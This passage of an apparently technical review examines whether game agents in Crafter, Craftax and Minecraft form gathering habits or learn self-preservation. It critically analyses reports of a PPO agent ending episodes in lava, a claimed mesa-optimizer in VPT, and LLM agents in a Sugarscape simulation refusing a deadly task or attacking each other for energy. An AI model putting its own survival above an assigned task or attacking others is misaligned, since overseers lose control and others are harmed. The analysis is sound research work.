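In one test, DreamerV3, the agent that learns a world model, trained for a million steps in each altered world. In the other, it trained in ordinary Crafter and then entered the altered worlds without further training.

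*Mars* also tested several methods with GPT-4, which received written descriptions of the screen. ReAct has the model reason in words between actions. A skill library stores successful plans for reuse. Induction from reflection adds a step in which the model writes down rules it has inferred. The last two methods gave the model five practice episodes in each world.

The table gives average rewards, out of a maximum of about 22.

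| Agent | Crafter | Terrain changed | Survival rules changed | Recipes changed | All three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained only in Crafter | 11.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 with ReAct | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4 with a skill library | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4 with induction from reflection | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

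Skilled Crafter players earned between 16 and 18 in the altered worlds after five episodes of practice, so the worlds are playable. The test also included PPO, but PPO earned only 1.9 in ordinary Crafter, so a drop in the altered worlds would not mean much.

In the world with new recipes, DreamerV3 earned a reward of 8.8 when trained there but 3.0 when trained only in Crafter. The lower score is roughly what one would expect if its gathering depended on Crafter's recipes, because an agent can earn three points by drinking, eating a cow and sleeping, none of which requires a recipe. But its reward also fell by more than half when only the terrain changed, so some of the loss comes from unfamiliar surroundings.

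An agent that tended to try collecting whatever was nearby should have done better, because it would soon have dug a diamond out of ordinary stone. But hitting stone without a pickaxe achieves nothing in Crafter, so training there discourages the one action that would have revealed the new rule. The recipes also never varied during DreamerV3's training, so it was never rewarded for checking them.

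The skill library's results resemble those of a game-specific routine. GPT-4 did slightly better with it than with ReAct in ordinary Crafter, but much worse once the recipes changed. In one case, the agent set out to mine a tree, accidentally mined grass and received wood. The library then saved "mine a tree" as the plan that had worked. The agent also collected diamonds more often than in ordinary Crafter, since it could now dig them out by hand, but it rarely used them as an ingredient and placed fewer tables.

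### Missing the new rules or persisting with the old

Telling an agent the new rules is one way to separate the two causes. *Mars* did this for GPT-4 with ReAct in the world that changes both survival rules and recipes, and the agent's reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9. In ordinary Crafter, telling the agent the rules raised its reward only from 7.7 to 7.9. Knowing the rules therefore cut the gap between the two worlds by about half, from 6.2 points to 3.0.

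The agent may still be using old materials, which could explain some of the remaining gap, but the difficulty of the world may also contribute. The agent must hold a sapling before it can drink, and cows approach and injure it. However, DreamerV3 earned 9.6 there after training, so a trained agent can cope with these conditions.

In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4 the rules of ordinary Crafter before it entered the altered worlds. This did no harm when only the terrain or the survival rules had changed. When the recipes had changed, its reward fell from 5.0 to 1.8, evidently because the old recipes misled it.

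Transcripts show how this can happen. In one, the model worked out that a table required two diamonds, then planned to mine grass for wood, place a table and make a wooden pickaxe. *Mars* interprets the wood as being for the table. However, the pickaxe does need wood, and the clearer mistake is that the plan leaves out the diamonds. In another transcript, the agent kept searching for a tree when it could have mined nearby stone without a tool.

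Neither case is good evidence of surplus collection. An agent that gathers wood because it has the wrong recipe for a table would gather the same amount without any habit. To demonstrate persistence, an experimenter would first have to confirm that the agent had learned the new recipe and could use it, then measure how much surplus it collected of the old material. The published scores count achievements rather than the amount of material collected. They can show that not knowing the rules affects performance, and that agents sometimes fail to apply rules they have been given, but they can't show that an agent keeps gathering a material after it stops being useful.

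Old beliefs can also prevent an agent from discovering changed rules. GPT-4 assumed that mining a diamond block required an iron pickaxe, so it didn't try mining one by hand, which would have yielded coal. When it once got coal this way by accident, it still recorded the rule that a diamond block yields a diamond. After five episodes of induction from reflection, the model had found at most 28% of the altered rules.

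### Agents that work out the rules

Later methods concentrate on learning the rules faster. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *WALL-E 2.0*, have a language model predict whether each action will succeed. Their system then improves the predictions as follows:

1. It compares each prediction with what happened in the game.
2. The language model infers rules from past play, such as the materials an item requires, and turns them into short programs.
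3. The system keeps the programs that together correct the most wrong predictions.
4. Before the agent acts, these programs check its plan and suggest a change if they predict failure.

The agent learned from about 5,600 steps of play, compared with a million for DreamerV3. Its average reward across the seven altered worlds was 6.7, against 5.5 for induction from reflection. Most of that gain came from the world that has new survival rules but the same recipes as Crafter, where the agent earned 13.8 and induction from reflection earned 7.7.

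*RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores knowledge about the roles that objects play. One role is "source of a material", which has separate entries for the material an object yields and the tool needed to collect it. A language model learns the roles in at most five episodes of ordinary Crafter. In an altered world, the agent keeps the general rules but revises which object has which role.

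The next table averages the rewards separately for worlds that keep Crafter's recipes and worlds that change them.

| Agent | Reported by | Three worlds with old recipes | Four worlds with new recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained only in Crafter | *Mars* | 5.2 | 2.5 |
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | *Mars* | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Induction from reflection, GPT-4 | *Mars* | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| WALL-E 2.0 | Zhou and colleagues | 10.0 | 4.2 |
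| Induction from reflection, GPT-5.6 Luna | Xiao and colleagues | 9.3 | 5.0 |
| RoleWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | Xiao and colleagues | 11.1 | 5.9 |

WALL-E 2.0 did much better than GPT-4 with induction from reflection where the recipes were familiar, but barely better where they were new. RoleWorld did better on new recipes, although DreamerV3 still scored higher after long training in each world. A newer language model isn't enough by itself to raise scores. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 3.0 across the seven worlds, below GPT-4's 4.6 in the earlier tests, though the two set-ups may differ.

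Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of their system to see which ones mattered. These tests used a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

| Version of the agent | Terrain changed | Survival rules changed | Recipes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all its beliefs from Crafter | 9.7 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| Revises details but not roles | 6.8 | 6.5 | 1.4 |
| Revises both, without prompts to test its beliefs | 8.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
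| Full system | 9.4 | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Knowledge from Crafter was enough when the recipes stayed the same but almost useless when they changed. In the world with changed recipes, the agent needed both to be able to reassign roles and to be prompted to test what it was unsure of. Replacing the language model's decisions with a hand-written planner raised the reward in that world from 6.8 to 8.3, so some of the original shortfall came from how the agent used its knowledge.

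An agent would need a general idea, such as the role "source of a material", to form a gathering habit that extends beyond trees and stone. But the designers built the system to organise its knowledge by role, so its success doesn't show that ordinary training produces such an idea.

### Altered recipes in Minecraft

Tests in Minecraft support the same conclusion. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) built an agent that learns recipes by experiment. They replaced the names of its actions with letters, so it couldn't tell from a name what an action would produce. A language model first guesses which items an action requires. The agent then removes one item at a time and repeats the action. For example, if it can make planks without a table but not without a log, it drops the table from the recipe and keeps the log.

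When Yu and Lu altered the crafting recipes, the agent ADAM still obtained diamonds. The agents they compared it with, including Voyager, got no further than raw iron within the step limit. Voyager draws on a language model's existing knowledge of Minecraft and had obtained diamonds in two of three attempts under the ordinary recipes. ADAM had a large advantage, though, because while learning a recipe it could restart the game with items it had already discovered instead of gathering them again for each experiment.

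An agent has to notice a rule change during a game before it can adapt to it. *NovelCraft* (2022) provides data for research on detecting novelty in Polycraft, a modified version of Minecraft. The agent's task is to make a pogo stick from resources such as wood and rubber, which takes about 60 actions. At every step it receives a picture and a text record that includes the materials it has collected. An experimenter could change the recipe midway and use the text record to measure how much of the old ingredients the agent kept gathering after it noticed the change.

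### Retraining VPT to make an iron sword

Testing a new reward, unlike testing a new recipe, requires further training. A small student project tried this with VPT, the Minecraft agent that first learned from human videos, by training it to make an iron sword. The students split the training into five phases, each with rewards for different materials on the way to the sword, and began each phase with the network from the previous one. They deducted 0.1 points per game tick and 50 points for dying, and also penalized the agent for departing from the previous phase's policy.

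The agent made no meaningful progress. It either kept its old behaviour or got worse and wandered randomly, even when the students varied the learning rate and the penalty for departing from the old policy over several orders of magnitude. They concluded that VPT probably contained a mesa-optimizer, a learned process that optimizes for its own goal. They thought this goal came from VPT's earlier training and overrode the new rewards.

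Simpler explanations fit at least as well. If the agent never obtains a rewarded material, it loses the same 0.1 points at each tick whatever it does, so training has no successful actions to strengthen. A strong penalty for departing from the old policy would then keep its behaviour unchanged. With a weak penalty, it could lose its old skills before it found anything to replace them, as VPT probably did when Baker and colleagues left the penalty out.

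The training was also very short. Each phase lasted 10,000 ticks, with ten copies of the game running at once. Even if every copy ran for all 10,000 ticks, the five phases totaled 500,000 ticks, or about seven hours of play. Baker and colleagues' reinforcement learning used over 30,000 times as many frames.

An old goal of making a diamond pickaxe wouldn't explain the failure well either, because making one requires wood, stone and iron, as does making an iron sword. An agent that competently pursued the old goal should have earned some of the new rewards along the way. The students also leave unclear which version of VPT they started from, describing it both as an early-game model and as one already trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe. The same project did change VPT's behaviour with a reward for exploring and surviving, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed inner goal that persists despite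 new rewards.

The students reported no success rates for the five phases, so we can't tell how far the agent got in any of them. The iron sword was also a poor test for a gathering habit, because it needs nearly the same materials as the old goal. A better experiment would reward VPT for reaching a visible landmark until it did so reliably, and count how many logs it still stopped to cut at several points in training. If the count fell quickly, that would suggest the old gathering was easy to unlearn. If it stayed high even though cutting logs slowed the agent down, that would be much better evidence of persistence than a failure to make a sword.

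## Whether hunger and the risk of death teach self-preservation

An agent in a survival game must stay alive to earn almost any reward, just as it needs wood to make almost any tool in Crafter. If training makes useful behavior habitual, an agent that has spent billions of steps eating, drinking and avoiding monsters should keep protecting itself even when it has nothing left to gain. The most detailed evidence from Crafter suggests otherwise, although that evidence depends on a rule about lava.

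### Two reasons to stay alive

A game can make survival worthwhile in two ways. Death ends the episode, so a dead agent loses every reward it would still have earned. The designer can also reward health or subtract points for dying. What an agent loses by dying in state $s$ is

$$\text{loss} = V(s) - r_{\text{death}}$$

where $V(s)$ is the value of playing on and $r_{\text{death}}$ is the reward it receives as it dies, which is usually zero or negative.

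The future reward that an agent loses by dying changes a great deal during an episode. If a Crafter agent is 10, 20 and 30 steps away from unlocking three achievements, they are worth a total of 2.46 points with a discount factor of 0.99. Later, when only a diamond 300 steps away is left, playing on is worth about 0.05 points. A 10% risk of death lowers the agent's expected reward by about 0.25 points in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

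Hafner (2021) points out that in many earlier games an agent could survive by doing nothing. Under the rules in Hafner's source code for Crafter, an idle player runs out of water at step 189 and dies at about step 340, even if no monster attacks it.

### Shelters and plantations

Hafner trained DreamerV2 for 50 million steps, 50 times the benchmark's budget, and watched it play. The agent dodged arrows or blocked them with stones. At night it hid from zombies in caves, including some it dug itself and closed with stones. It sometimes planted many saplings, defended them against monsters and ate the fruit. Hafner describes this behaviour without counting it, so it isn't clear how often the agent built a shelter or whether it did so in every training run.

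A shelter is worth building because it protects the player during sleep. In the source code, a zombie takes two health points from a player who is awake and seven from one who is asleep. One hit during sleep lowers the reward by 0.7 points and leaves a player who had full health with two of nine health points. A player who falls asleep with a rest level of 2 needs about 77 steps to refill it, which gives zombies plenty of time to arrive. They can't walk through stone, so one block in the shelter's entrance keeps them out.

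The plantations look more like stockpiling. Only the first planted sapling and the first eaten plant earn a point, and Hafner interprets the extra saplings as a way to secure a steady food supply. But the agent could also be planting many saplings to earn the single point for eating one. A sapling needs just over 300 steps to ripen and grows only while the player is nearby, and a cow, zombie or skeleton destroys it by spending a single step beside it. If each sapling has a 10% chance of surviving that long, planting ten instead of one raises the chance of getting a ripe plant from 10% to 65%. Checking whether the agent keeps planting after it eats its first plant could separate the two explanations.

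In either case, survival was still useful to this agent because it usually had several achievements left to unlock, as it rarely made iron tools.

### Ending the episode in lava

Naderi and colleagues studied a much stronger agent, the PPO agent whose critic gave a lower value to a full inventory. It often collected nearly everything and then walked into lava. This happened in 69.0% of its 10,000 test episodes. The rate was 78.0% when the agent had collected a diamond and 64.2% when it hadn't. About three in five of the lava deaths therefore came in episodes without a diamond.

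Just before the agent entered the lava:

- its food, water or rest was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases;
- it had full health in 57.2%;
- the critic's estimate of future reward was negative in 71.8%.

These figures would be more informative if compared with the same figures for late states in which the agent kept playing. Still, the high share with full health shows that the agent usually wasn't about to die from its injuries.

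The paper compares the agent to people in despair, but discounting can explain the behaviour. Suppose an agent in full health has no achievements left to unlock. It can gain health reward only by first losing health. If it loses a point now and regains it ten steps later, the two rewards are together worth

$$-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.0096$$

The agent loses a little because the penalty comes first. In the original game's code, an awake player needs up to 26 steps to regain a point, and the loss is about 0.023 when it takes all 26.

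Losses this small make playing on only slightly worse than ending the episode, but hunger and thirst make it much worse. Under the original rules, a player with a water level of 2 reaches zero within 42 steps unless it drinks, and then loses a health point about every 16 steps. If it starts from full health and never drinks again, it loses all nine points over 144 steps, a discounted loss of 0.44. Entering lava carries no penalty in this version of the game, according to Naderi and colleagues. The agent could look for water instead, but finding it brings almost no benefit because so little reward is left to collect.

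An uncollected diamond doesn't necessarily change this. If the agent has a 35% chance of reaching it 300 steps from now, the diamond is currently worth less than 0.02 points, or about a fifth of the penalty for losing one health point.

If the policy were certain to enter the lava on the next step, an accurate critic would predict zero. The critic's estimates were negative, so it may have been inaccurate, or the policy may have kept some chance of staying where it was and losing health.

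The agent had learned when food and water matter. Naderi and colleagues took 9,473 states from five steps before the agent drank, then varied its health and water level and removed the water in view. In 82.3% of them, the water raised the critic's estimate most when both health and the water level were low. The result was similar for cows and hunger, at 83.2%. The critic's estimates therefore reflected the danger of thirst, but the agent still ended most episodes in lava. This is evidence against the idea that practice at surviving gave it a general drive to survive.

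Craftax-Classic, where Naderi and colleagues trained their agent, also shows a limit of the proofs about shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar assume that no reward is negative, but in this game playing on can have a value below zero, while lava acts as a shutdown state with a value of zero.

### Subtracting points for death

Naderi and colleagues trained a second agent for 10 billion steps with the same settings, except that it lost 2 points whenever it died, including in lava. They report that it no longer ended its episodes this way. It also found diamonds and ate ripe plants more often, so the first agent had been giving up achievements it could have earned. The first agent may still have been maximising its discounted reward, since those achievements were many steps away.

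This also makes it unlikely that most of the lava endings were accidents, because the same kind of agent could avoid lava when it had a reason to. But Naderi and colleagues trained only one agent under each rule, so the improvement could be larger or smaller in other runs.

The penalty mainly gives the agent a reason to postpone death. After discounting, the penalty is 2 points for dying immediately, 0.73 for dying after 100 steps, and 0.01 for dying after 500. The designer now rewards survival directly, as MineRL's Treechop task does with logs, so the second agent's caution is not evidence that it learned self-preservation as a means to other rewards.

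### Whether lava is free

In the original Crafter, the source code sets a player's health to zero when the player steps on lava, so a player who enters at full health loses 0.9 points under the usual health reward. Hafner left out a separate penalty for dying because the reward already penalizes lost health.

Craftax-Classic seems to differ from Crafter here, although *Craftax* (2024), which introduced it, describes it as a rewrite of that game. Naderi and colleagues state that lava ends an episode in Craftax-Classic without any negative reward. EnvPool's developers have reimplemented Craftax and test their version against the official program. Their documentation lists lava and death as separate ways for an episode of the classic game to end. That would fit with lava ending the game without first reducing health to zero, but the documentation doesn't give the reward.

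The table compares the options for an agent at full health with no achievements left to earn. It assumes a discount factor of 0.99 and the same rate of health loss in both versions.

| Option | Original Crafter | Craftax-Classic | Craftax-Classic with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter lava now | −0.90 | 0 | −2.00 |
| Run out of water now and never drink again | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.92 |
| Lose one health point and regain it after ten steps | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

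Lava is the best of these options in Craftax-Classic and the worst under the other two sets of rules. DreamerV2 learned to build shelters in the original game, so the difference in rules may partly explain the contrast between the two agents. DreamerV2 also had more rewards left to earn and used a different algorithm.

A researcher could test this by making lava in Craftax-Classic take all of the player's health, then training a new agent. The experiment would need little compute, since *Craftax* reports that a billion steps of PPO training take less than an hour on one graphics processor. If the new agent stopped entering lava, the rule change would be enough to explain the behaviour. The agent might still take other risks late in the episode, because it would have little future reward to lose.

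### Rewarding a return to normal

Homeostatic reinforcement learning bases reward on the body's condition. Homeostasis is the process by which animals keep quantities such as body temperature close to a set point. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed the approach in the 2010s to connect homeostasis with learning from reward.

They define a drive $D$, which measures how far the body is from its set points. In a simple version with several internal levels $h_i$ and set points $h_i^*$,

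$$D_t = \sum_i \left|h_i^* - h_{i,t}\right| \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

An action earns a reward if it brings the body closer to its set points. Suppose the set point for food is 9 and a cow restores 6. Eating the cow at a food level of 3 reduces the drive from 6 to 0 and earns 6 points. Eating it at a level of 9 earns nothing if 9 is the maximum, and loses points if the level can go higher.

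This reward discourages overeating, but it doesn't directly affect what an agent stores outside its body. A field of saplings, for example, doesn't change the agent's drive until it eats the fruit. If a homeostatic agent planted more saplings than it needed for its next meal, it would be gathering them as a means to later meals, and an experimenter could ask whether the surplus was a sensible reserve.

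Crafter's health reward has the same form, with a drive of $D = (9 - \text{health})/10$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted health rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - \left[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}D_t + \gamma^{T-1}D_T\right]$$

The part in square brackets is a weighted average of the drive after the first state, since its weights add up to 1. An agent that maximises the total therefore keeps its average distance from the set point as small as possible. Keramati and Gutkin showed that, in this sense, collecting reward and keeping the body stable are the same problem.

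The formula also explains the problem with lava. In the original game, entering lava immediately raises the drive to its maximum of 0.9, so no other course of action can give a lower total health reward. In Craftax-Classic, an agent that enters lava at full health ends with a drive of zero, which gives it the best total available. A homeostatic reward therefore deters an agent from entering lava only if the designer counts death as a large departure from the set point.

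Naoto Yoshida and colleagues have since trained deep neural networks with homeostatic rewards, which depend on how steady an agent keeps the internal levels of its simulated body by finding food. If such an agent continued to eat after completing every other task, it would be doing what it was rewarded for. An experimenter testing whether it had also learned self-preservation as a means to later rewards would need a danger that threatens those rewards without first changing the agent's internal levels.

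### Gathering without survival in Minecraft

The student project that failed to retrain VPT to make an iron sword also tested whether rewards for items alone would teach survival in Minecraft. The students started with a version of VPT already trained to obtain a diamond pickaxe. They gave it 1 point for common items such as wood and dirt, 5 for items such as coal and 25 for rarer materials, with no limit on quantity. Eating, building shelters and avoiding injury earned no points, but surviving could still raise the agent's score because a living agent can keep collecting items.

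The agent gathered both common and rare materials but didn't learn to eat or build shelters, and it consistently died of hunger or dangers at night. The students describe this outcome but give no counts. They suggest that the starting model had no survival skills to build on, and that the connection between staying alive and collecting more items was too indirect for the agent to discover.

VPT's earlier training may explain part of this. Its rewarded episodes lasted ten minutes, the same length as daytime in Minecraft. If those episodes began in the morning, as new worlds normally do, the agent had almost no rewarded practice at night. It could collect what it needed for a diamond pickaxe before hunger or darkness became a serious threat.

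In another experiment, the students rewarded exploration and survival directly:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Each step alive | 0.0002 |
| Exploring a new area of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Finding a new biome, such as a desert | 100 |
| Each unit of damage | −2 |
| Death | −300 |

The students also started 70% of the episodes at night, because an agent that dies at night normally restarts in daylight and would otherwise get too little practice in the dark. They report that the agent learned to explore, avoid monsters at night, and avoid drowning and dangerous falls.

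The reward for each step contributed little to this. An agent would have to stay alive for 10,000 steps to earn as much as it got for exploring one small area. The penalty for death equaled the reward for exploring 150 such areas. The two experiments also differed in their starting times and in the reward for exploring, so they don't show that the penalty alone caused the difference.

The first experiment is still evidence against the idea that agents learn gathering and self-preservation together. Both help with many goals, but this agent had practised gathering and not surviving. A few extra points for later items didn't make up for the missing skills. The agent might have learned to eat with longer training, so the result shows only that a reward for collecting didn't quickly teach it to survive.

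### Language models in a world with food and poison

Language models are trained on a lot of text about hunger and death before they enter any game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight of them in a simulation based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of agents competing for resources. Agents move around a 30-by-30 grid. Each move uses 2 units of energy, and standing still uses 1. Reaching a food source adds 50, and an agent that runs out of energy dies.

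The agents received no reward, and the simulation didn't change the models. At each step, a prompt described the surroundings and the model chose an action. The instructions didn't tell it to survive, but they did explain that it would die without energy.

In the main test, the researchers told the agent to go north and collect treasure within 20 steps. In one version the way was safe. In the other, they warned the agent that it had to cross a poison area and would die soon after stepping on it. In a separate test, they placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, and let them share energy or kill each other for it. They repeated this test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model complied with the treasure task or attacked the other agent.

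| Model | Complied, safe route | Complied, poison | Attacked, ordinary prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 33 | 83 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 83 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

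In three models, compliance fell from 100% to 33% when the route crossed poison. All the percentages are consistent with six trials per condition, which would mean each of these models complied six times without poison and twice with it. In a single model, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time, but chance is a less likely explanation for the same drop in three models.

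Masumori and Ikegami interpret agents' refusal to cross the poison as self-preservation overriding the task. But the prompt included a warning that an agent entering the poison would die soon, and a dead agent can't collect treasure. Agents advanced up to 14 steps north on the safe route. On the poisoned route, even the models that always complied averaged only 6.7 steps, so the poison probably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that turned back may have judged the task impossible. A better test would let the agent finish the task first and kill it afterwards, so that refusing could help the agent survive but not help it complete the task.

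A general survival instinct should also produce consistent behavior across tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always complied when the route crossed poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, but it never attacked, and it shared its energy in 83% of trials even though sharing shortened its life.

GPT-4o attacked in one of six trials with the added sentence about a game, compared with five of six without it. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its aggression under the ordinary prompt may have reflected a real survival instinct, since it mostly disappeared when the model was only playing. However, the model may have been choosing whatever suited the scene in the prompt, which would also lead to fewer attacks in a game. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a change at least that large about 8% of the time.

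The prompt also made the scene resemble a story about living creatures by reporting each agent's age and descendants and asking for its "thoughts and feelings". The researchers checked one phrase, replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording, and saw similar behaviour. Their explanation is that the models picked up reasoning about survival by learning to predict people's writing, which is full of it. This explanation doesn't require the models to have learned to survive in the simulation.

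The Crafter agents learned to eat and shelter because doing so led to reward, and the PPO agent mostly stopped protecting itself when little reward was left. The Sugarscape models had already learned patterns from human writing, and the prompt influenced which ones they followed. They may therefore act cautiously even when survival brings no reward, as they did in this experiment.

They also gathered more than they could soon use. In a test with a single agent, GPT-4.1 collected nearly 3,000 units of energy in 200 steps, although moving on every step would have used only 400. But it had no other task and didn't know how long the simulation would last, so a large reserve was reasonable. An experimenter could call the reserve surplus only if the model still went out of its way for food when given a short task and a known end.

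## Language-model agents that plan their gathering

A Crafter agent trained by reinforcement learning has to learn by trial and error that making a pickaxe requires wood, and it may never represent how much. A language-model agent has usually read the recipe, so it can work out how many logs it needs before cutting any. An observer can also find in its plan a figure for how much wood is enough.

To obtain an item, most of these agents get the recipes from the language model or a database, work backward from the item to raw materials, and subtract what they already hold. They then pass each remaining sub-goal, such as "cut 3 logs", to a controller, which may be a trained network that operates the mouse and keyboard or a program that calls ready-made functions.

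### A stone pickaxe from an empty inventory

For each item $i$, the planner has to work out how many times to craft or mine it:

$$n_i = \max\left(0,\ \left\lceil \frac{d_i - h_i}{y_i} \right\rceil\right)$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of that item the rest of the plan requires, $h_i$ is the number the agent holds, and $y_i$ is how many it gets each time. The half-brackets mean rounding up. In Minecraft, one log makes four planks and two planks make four sticks. Starting from a stone pickaxe with nothing in the inventory, the planner gets these numbers:

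| Item | What requires it | Number needed | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone pickaxe | The goal | 1 | Crafts it once |
| Cobblestone | Stone pickaxe (3) | 3 | Mines 3 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Mining the cobblestone | 1 | Crafts it once |
| Crafting table | Both pickaxes | 1 | Crafts it once |
| Sticks | Stone pickaxe (2), wooden pickaxe (2) | 4 | Crafts once, for 4 |
| Planks | Crafting table (4), wooden pickaxe (3), sticks (2) | 9 | Crafts three times, for 12 |
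| Logs | Planks | 3 | Cuts 3 |

The agent then carries out the plan in the opposite direction:

1. Cut 3 logs.
2. Turn them into 12 planks.
3. Make a crafting table, which leaves 8 planks.
4. Make 4 sticks, which leaves 6 planks.
5. Place the table and make a wooden pickaxe, which leaves 3 planks and 2 sticks.
6. Mine 3 cobblestones.
7. Return to the table and make the stone pickaxe from the cobblestones and the last 2 sticks.

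The plan needs nine planks and two logs give only eight, so the agent needs a third log, which leaves three planks over. That is one plank short of a second table, so a fourth log is a sensible reserve if the agent expects to mine a long way from its first table.

If the agent already has some items, it has to subtract them from what it needs. Suppose it has a wooden pickaxe and one log but no table nearby. It needs four planks for a table and two for sticks, which takes two logs, so it cuts one more.

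A planner can gather more wood than it needs because of an arithmetic error, without any inclination to hoard. If it rounds up to whole logs separately for the table (one log), the wooden pickaxe with its sticks (two logs) and the sticks for the stone pickaxe (one log), it will plan for four logs instead of three. Correcting the arithmetic would remove the extra log, which an observer who saw only the inventory might mistake for a habit.

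### The designs behind current agents

In Voyager (2023), a language model writes programs that control a Minecraft character through Mineflayer, an open-source bot library. An automatic curriculum proposes tasks one at a time, and the agent adds the programs it writes to a skill library. The curriculum is meant to encourage exploration, so it has no final item to work backward from. Reusing a stored program can repeat an old quantity in a new task, so an agent that saved a program for cutting five logs may cut five when the next recipe needs two.

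*Better, Faster, Stronger* ran a version of Voyager in Crafter with the model GPT-5.4-mini. Voyager's stored functions rarely called one another. Its library contained 0.05% of the possible links between functions, compared with 14.9% for a rival method that rewrites its library as it learns. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the share of links tends to fall as a library grows, but Voyager's low share still suggests that it collected programs for particular situations rather than a few general ones. The agent stopped learning after its library outgrew the amount of text the model could read at once. Unlike the original Voyager, this version couldn't retry a failed program from the same position, and every method in the test averaged less than 30% of the achievements.

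Ghost in the Minecraft (2023) is closer to the worked example. It uses written knowledge about the game to break a goal into sub-goals until each is simple enough to carry out. JARVIS-1 (2023) and Optimus-1 (2024) add a memory of earlier play in images and text, and use learned controllers to find and collect things on the screen.

### Checking the inventory after each step

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these parts. Its Minecraft version writes each sub-goal as an action, an item and a number, such as crafting one iron pickaxe. A graph of 613 items, built mainly from the game's recipe files, supplies a complete plan for any target. A program removes the steps that the inventory already covers, and GPT-4o chooses among the rest. Separate controllers, including parts of JARVIS-1, move the character and work the crafting menu. The agent goes on to the next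 sub-goal only when an inventory check finds the required number of the item.

The table gives success rates in percent. The figures for Optimus-1 come from its own paper.

| Highest material required | Number of tasks | StructAgent | Optimus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood | 12 | 100 | 99 |
| Stone | 10 | 70 | 92 |
| Iron | 17 | 65 | 47 |
| Gold | 7 | 86 | 9 |
| Redstone | 7 | 57 | 25 |
| All tasks | 53 | 76 | 59 |

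StructAgent's percentages are all consistent with a single pass-or-fail result per task, so 86% for gold would mean it passed six of seven tasks. Its advantage on gold is too large to be due to chance, even with so few tasks, but its exact success rates are uncertain.

Wu and colleagues also describe how Optimus-1 failed to make a wooden pickaxe on its first attempt. Its plan left out the planks needed for the crafting table, so it had to cut another log and make four more planks. An agent that forgot the table would plan for five planks and cut two logs, which make eight. After making the table and the sticks, it would have two planks left, one too few for the pickaxe. Planners sometimes gather too little as well, and an agent that has often run short might reasonably gather extra.

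StructAgent itself sometimes planned to gather more than it needed. Its recipe graph stored the largest amount of an ingredient that a plan might need, and GPT-4o didn't reduce it to what the recipe required. In one type of failure, the agent held 10 cobblestones, the plan's target was 11, and the program had removed every step except mining more cobblestone. The agent over-collected because of the number stored in the graph, and it would have stopped at 10 if that number had been 10.

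Memory caused a different error that looks much more like a gathering routine. Optimus-1's method first searches memory for a similar past success and uses the recipe graph only if it finds none. Wu and colleagues tested this method with a memory of seven successful stone tasks and no iron ones. For iron items, the search returned a stone plan, and GPT-4o produced a plan that stopped at wood or stone. The agent failed all 17 iron tasks, but passed 11 of them when it received both the recipe plan and the remembered experience.

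This agent repeated the collecting sequence from the most similar goal it knew, as expected of an agent with a game-specific routine. But its routine was stored in a searchable memory rather than a trained network, and the researchers fixed most of the problem without any training. A reinforcement-learning agent would probably have needed new experience to improve as much.

### Finding ore the agent can't see

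An agent that knows a pickaxe takes three pieces of iron still has to find the iron. Many Minecraft agents avoid this problem, though their designers don't say so. When a language model calls a function such as "mine diamond ore", the function searches the game's record of nearby blocks, including those behind solid rock, and moves the agent to the right one.

In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game in which they could switch this ability off. They tested six language models in ten worlds, five times per world under each condition. The agents had one hour of game time to work toward opening the portal to the End, Minecraft's last region. The next table shows how often they reached a diamond.

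| Agent | Knows only what has been in view | Functions can look through rock |
|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models | 32–40% | 76–94% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest | 72% | 82% or more |

The lower bound for Kimi K3.1 Pro is the share of its runs that reached obsidian, a later milestone.

The researchers then tested one of the mid-sized models, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, on each stage separately, with the materials for that stage already in its inventory. In stages where everything it needed was visible or supplied, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts without the extra knowledge and 149 of 150 with it. In stages where it had to find something hidden, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts without the extra knowledge and 125 of 150 with it. This model, at least, can almost always work through familiar recipes, and most of its failures come from searching.

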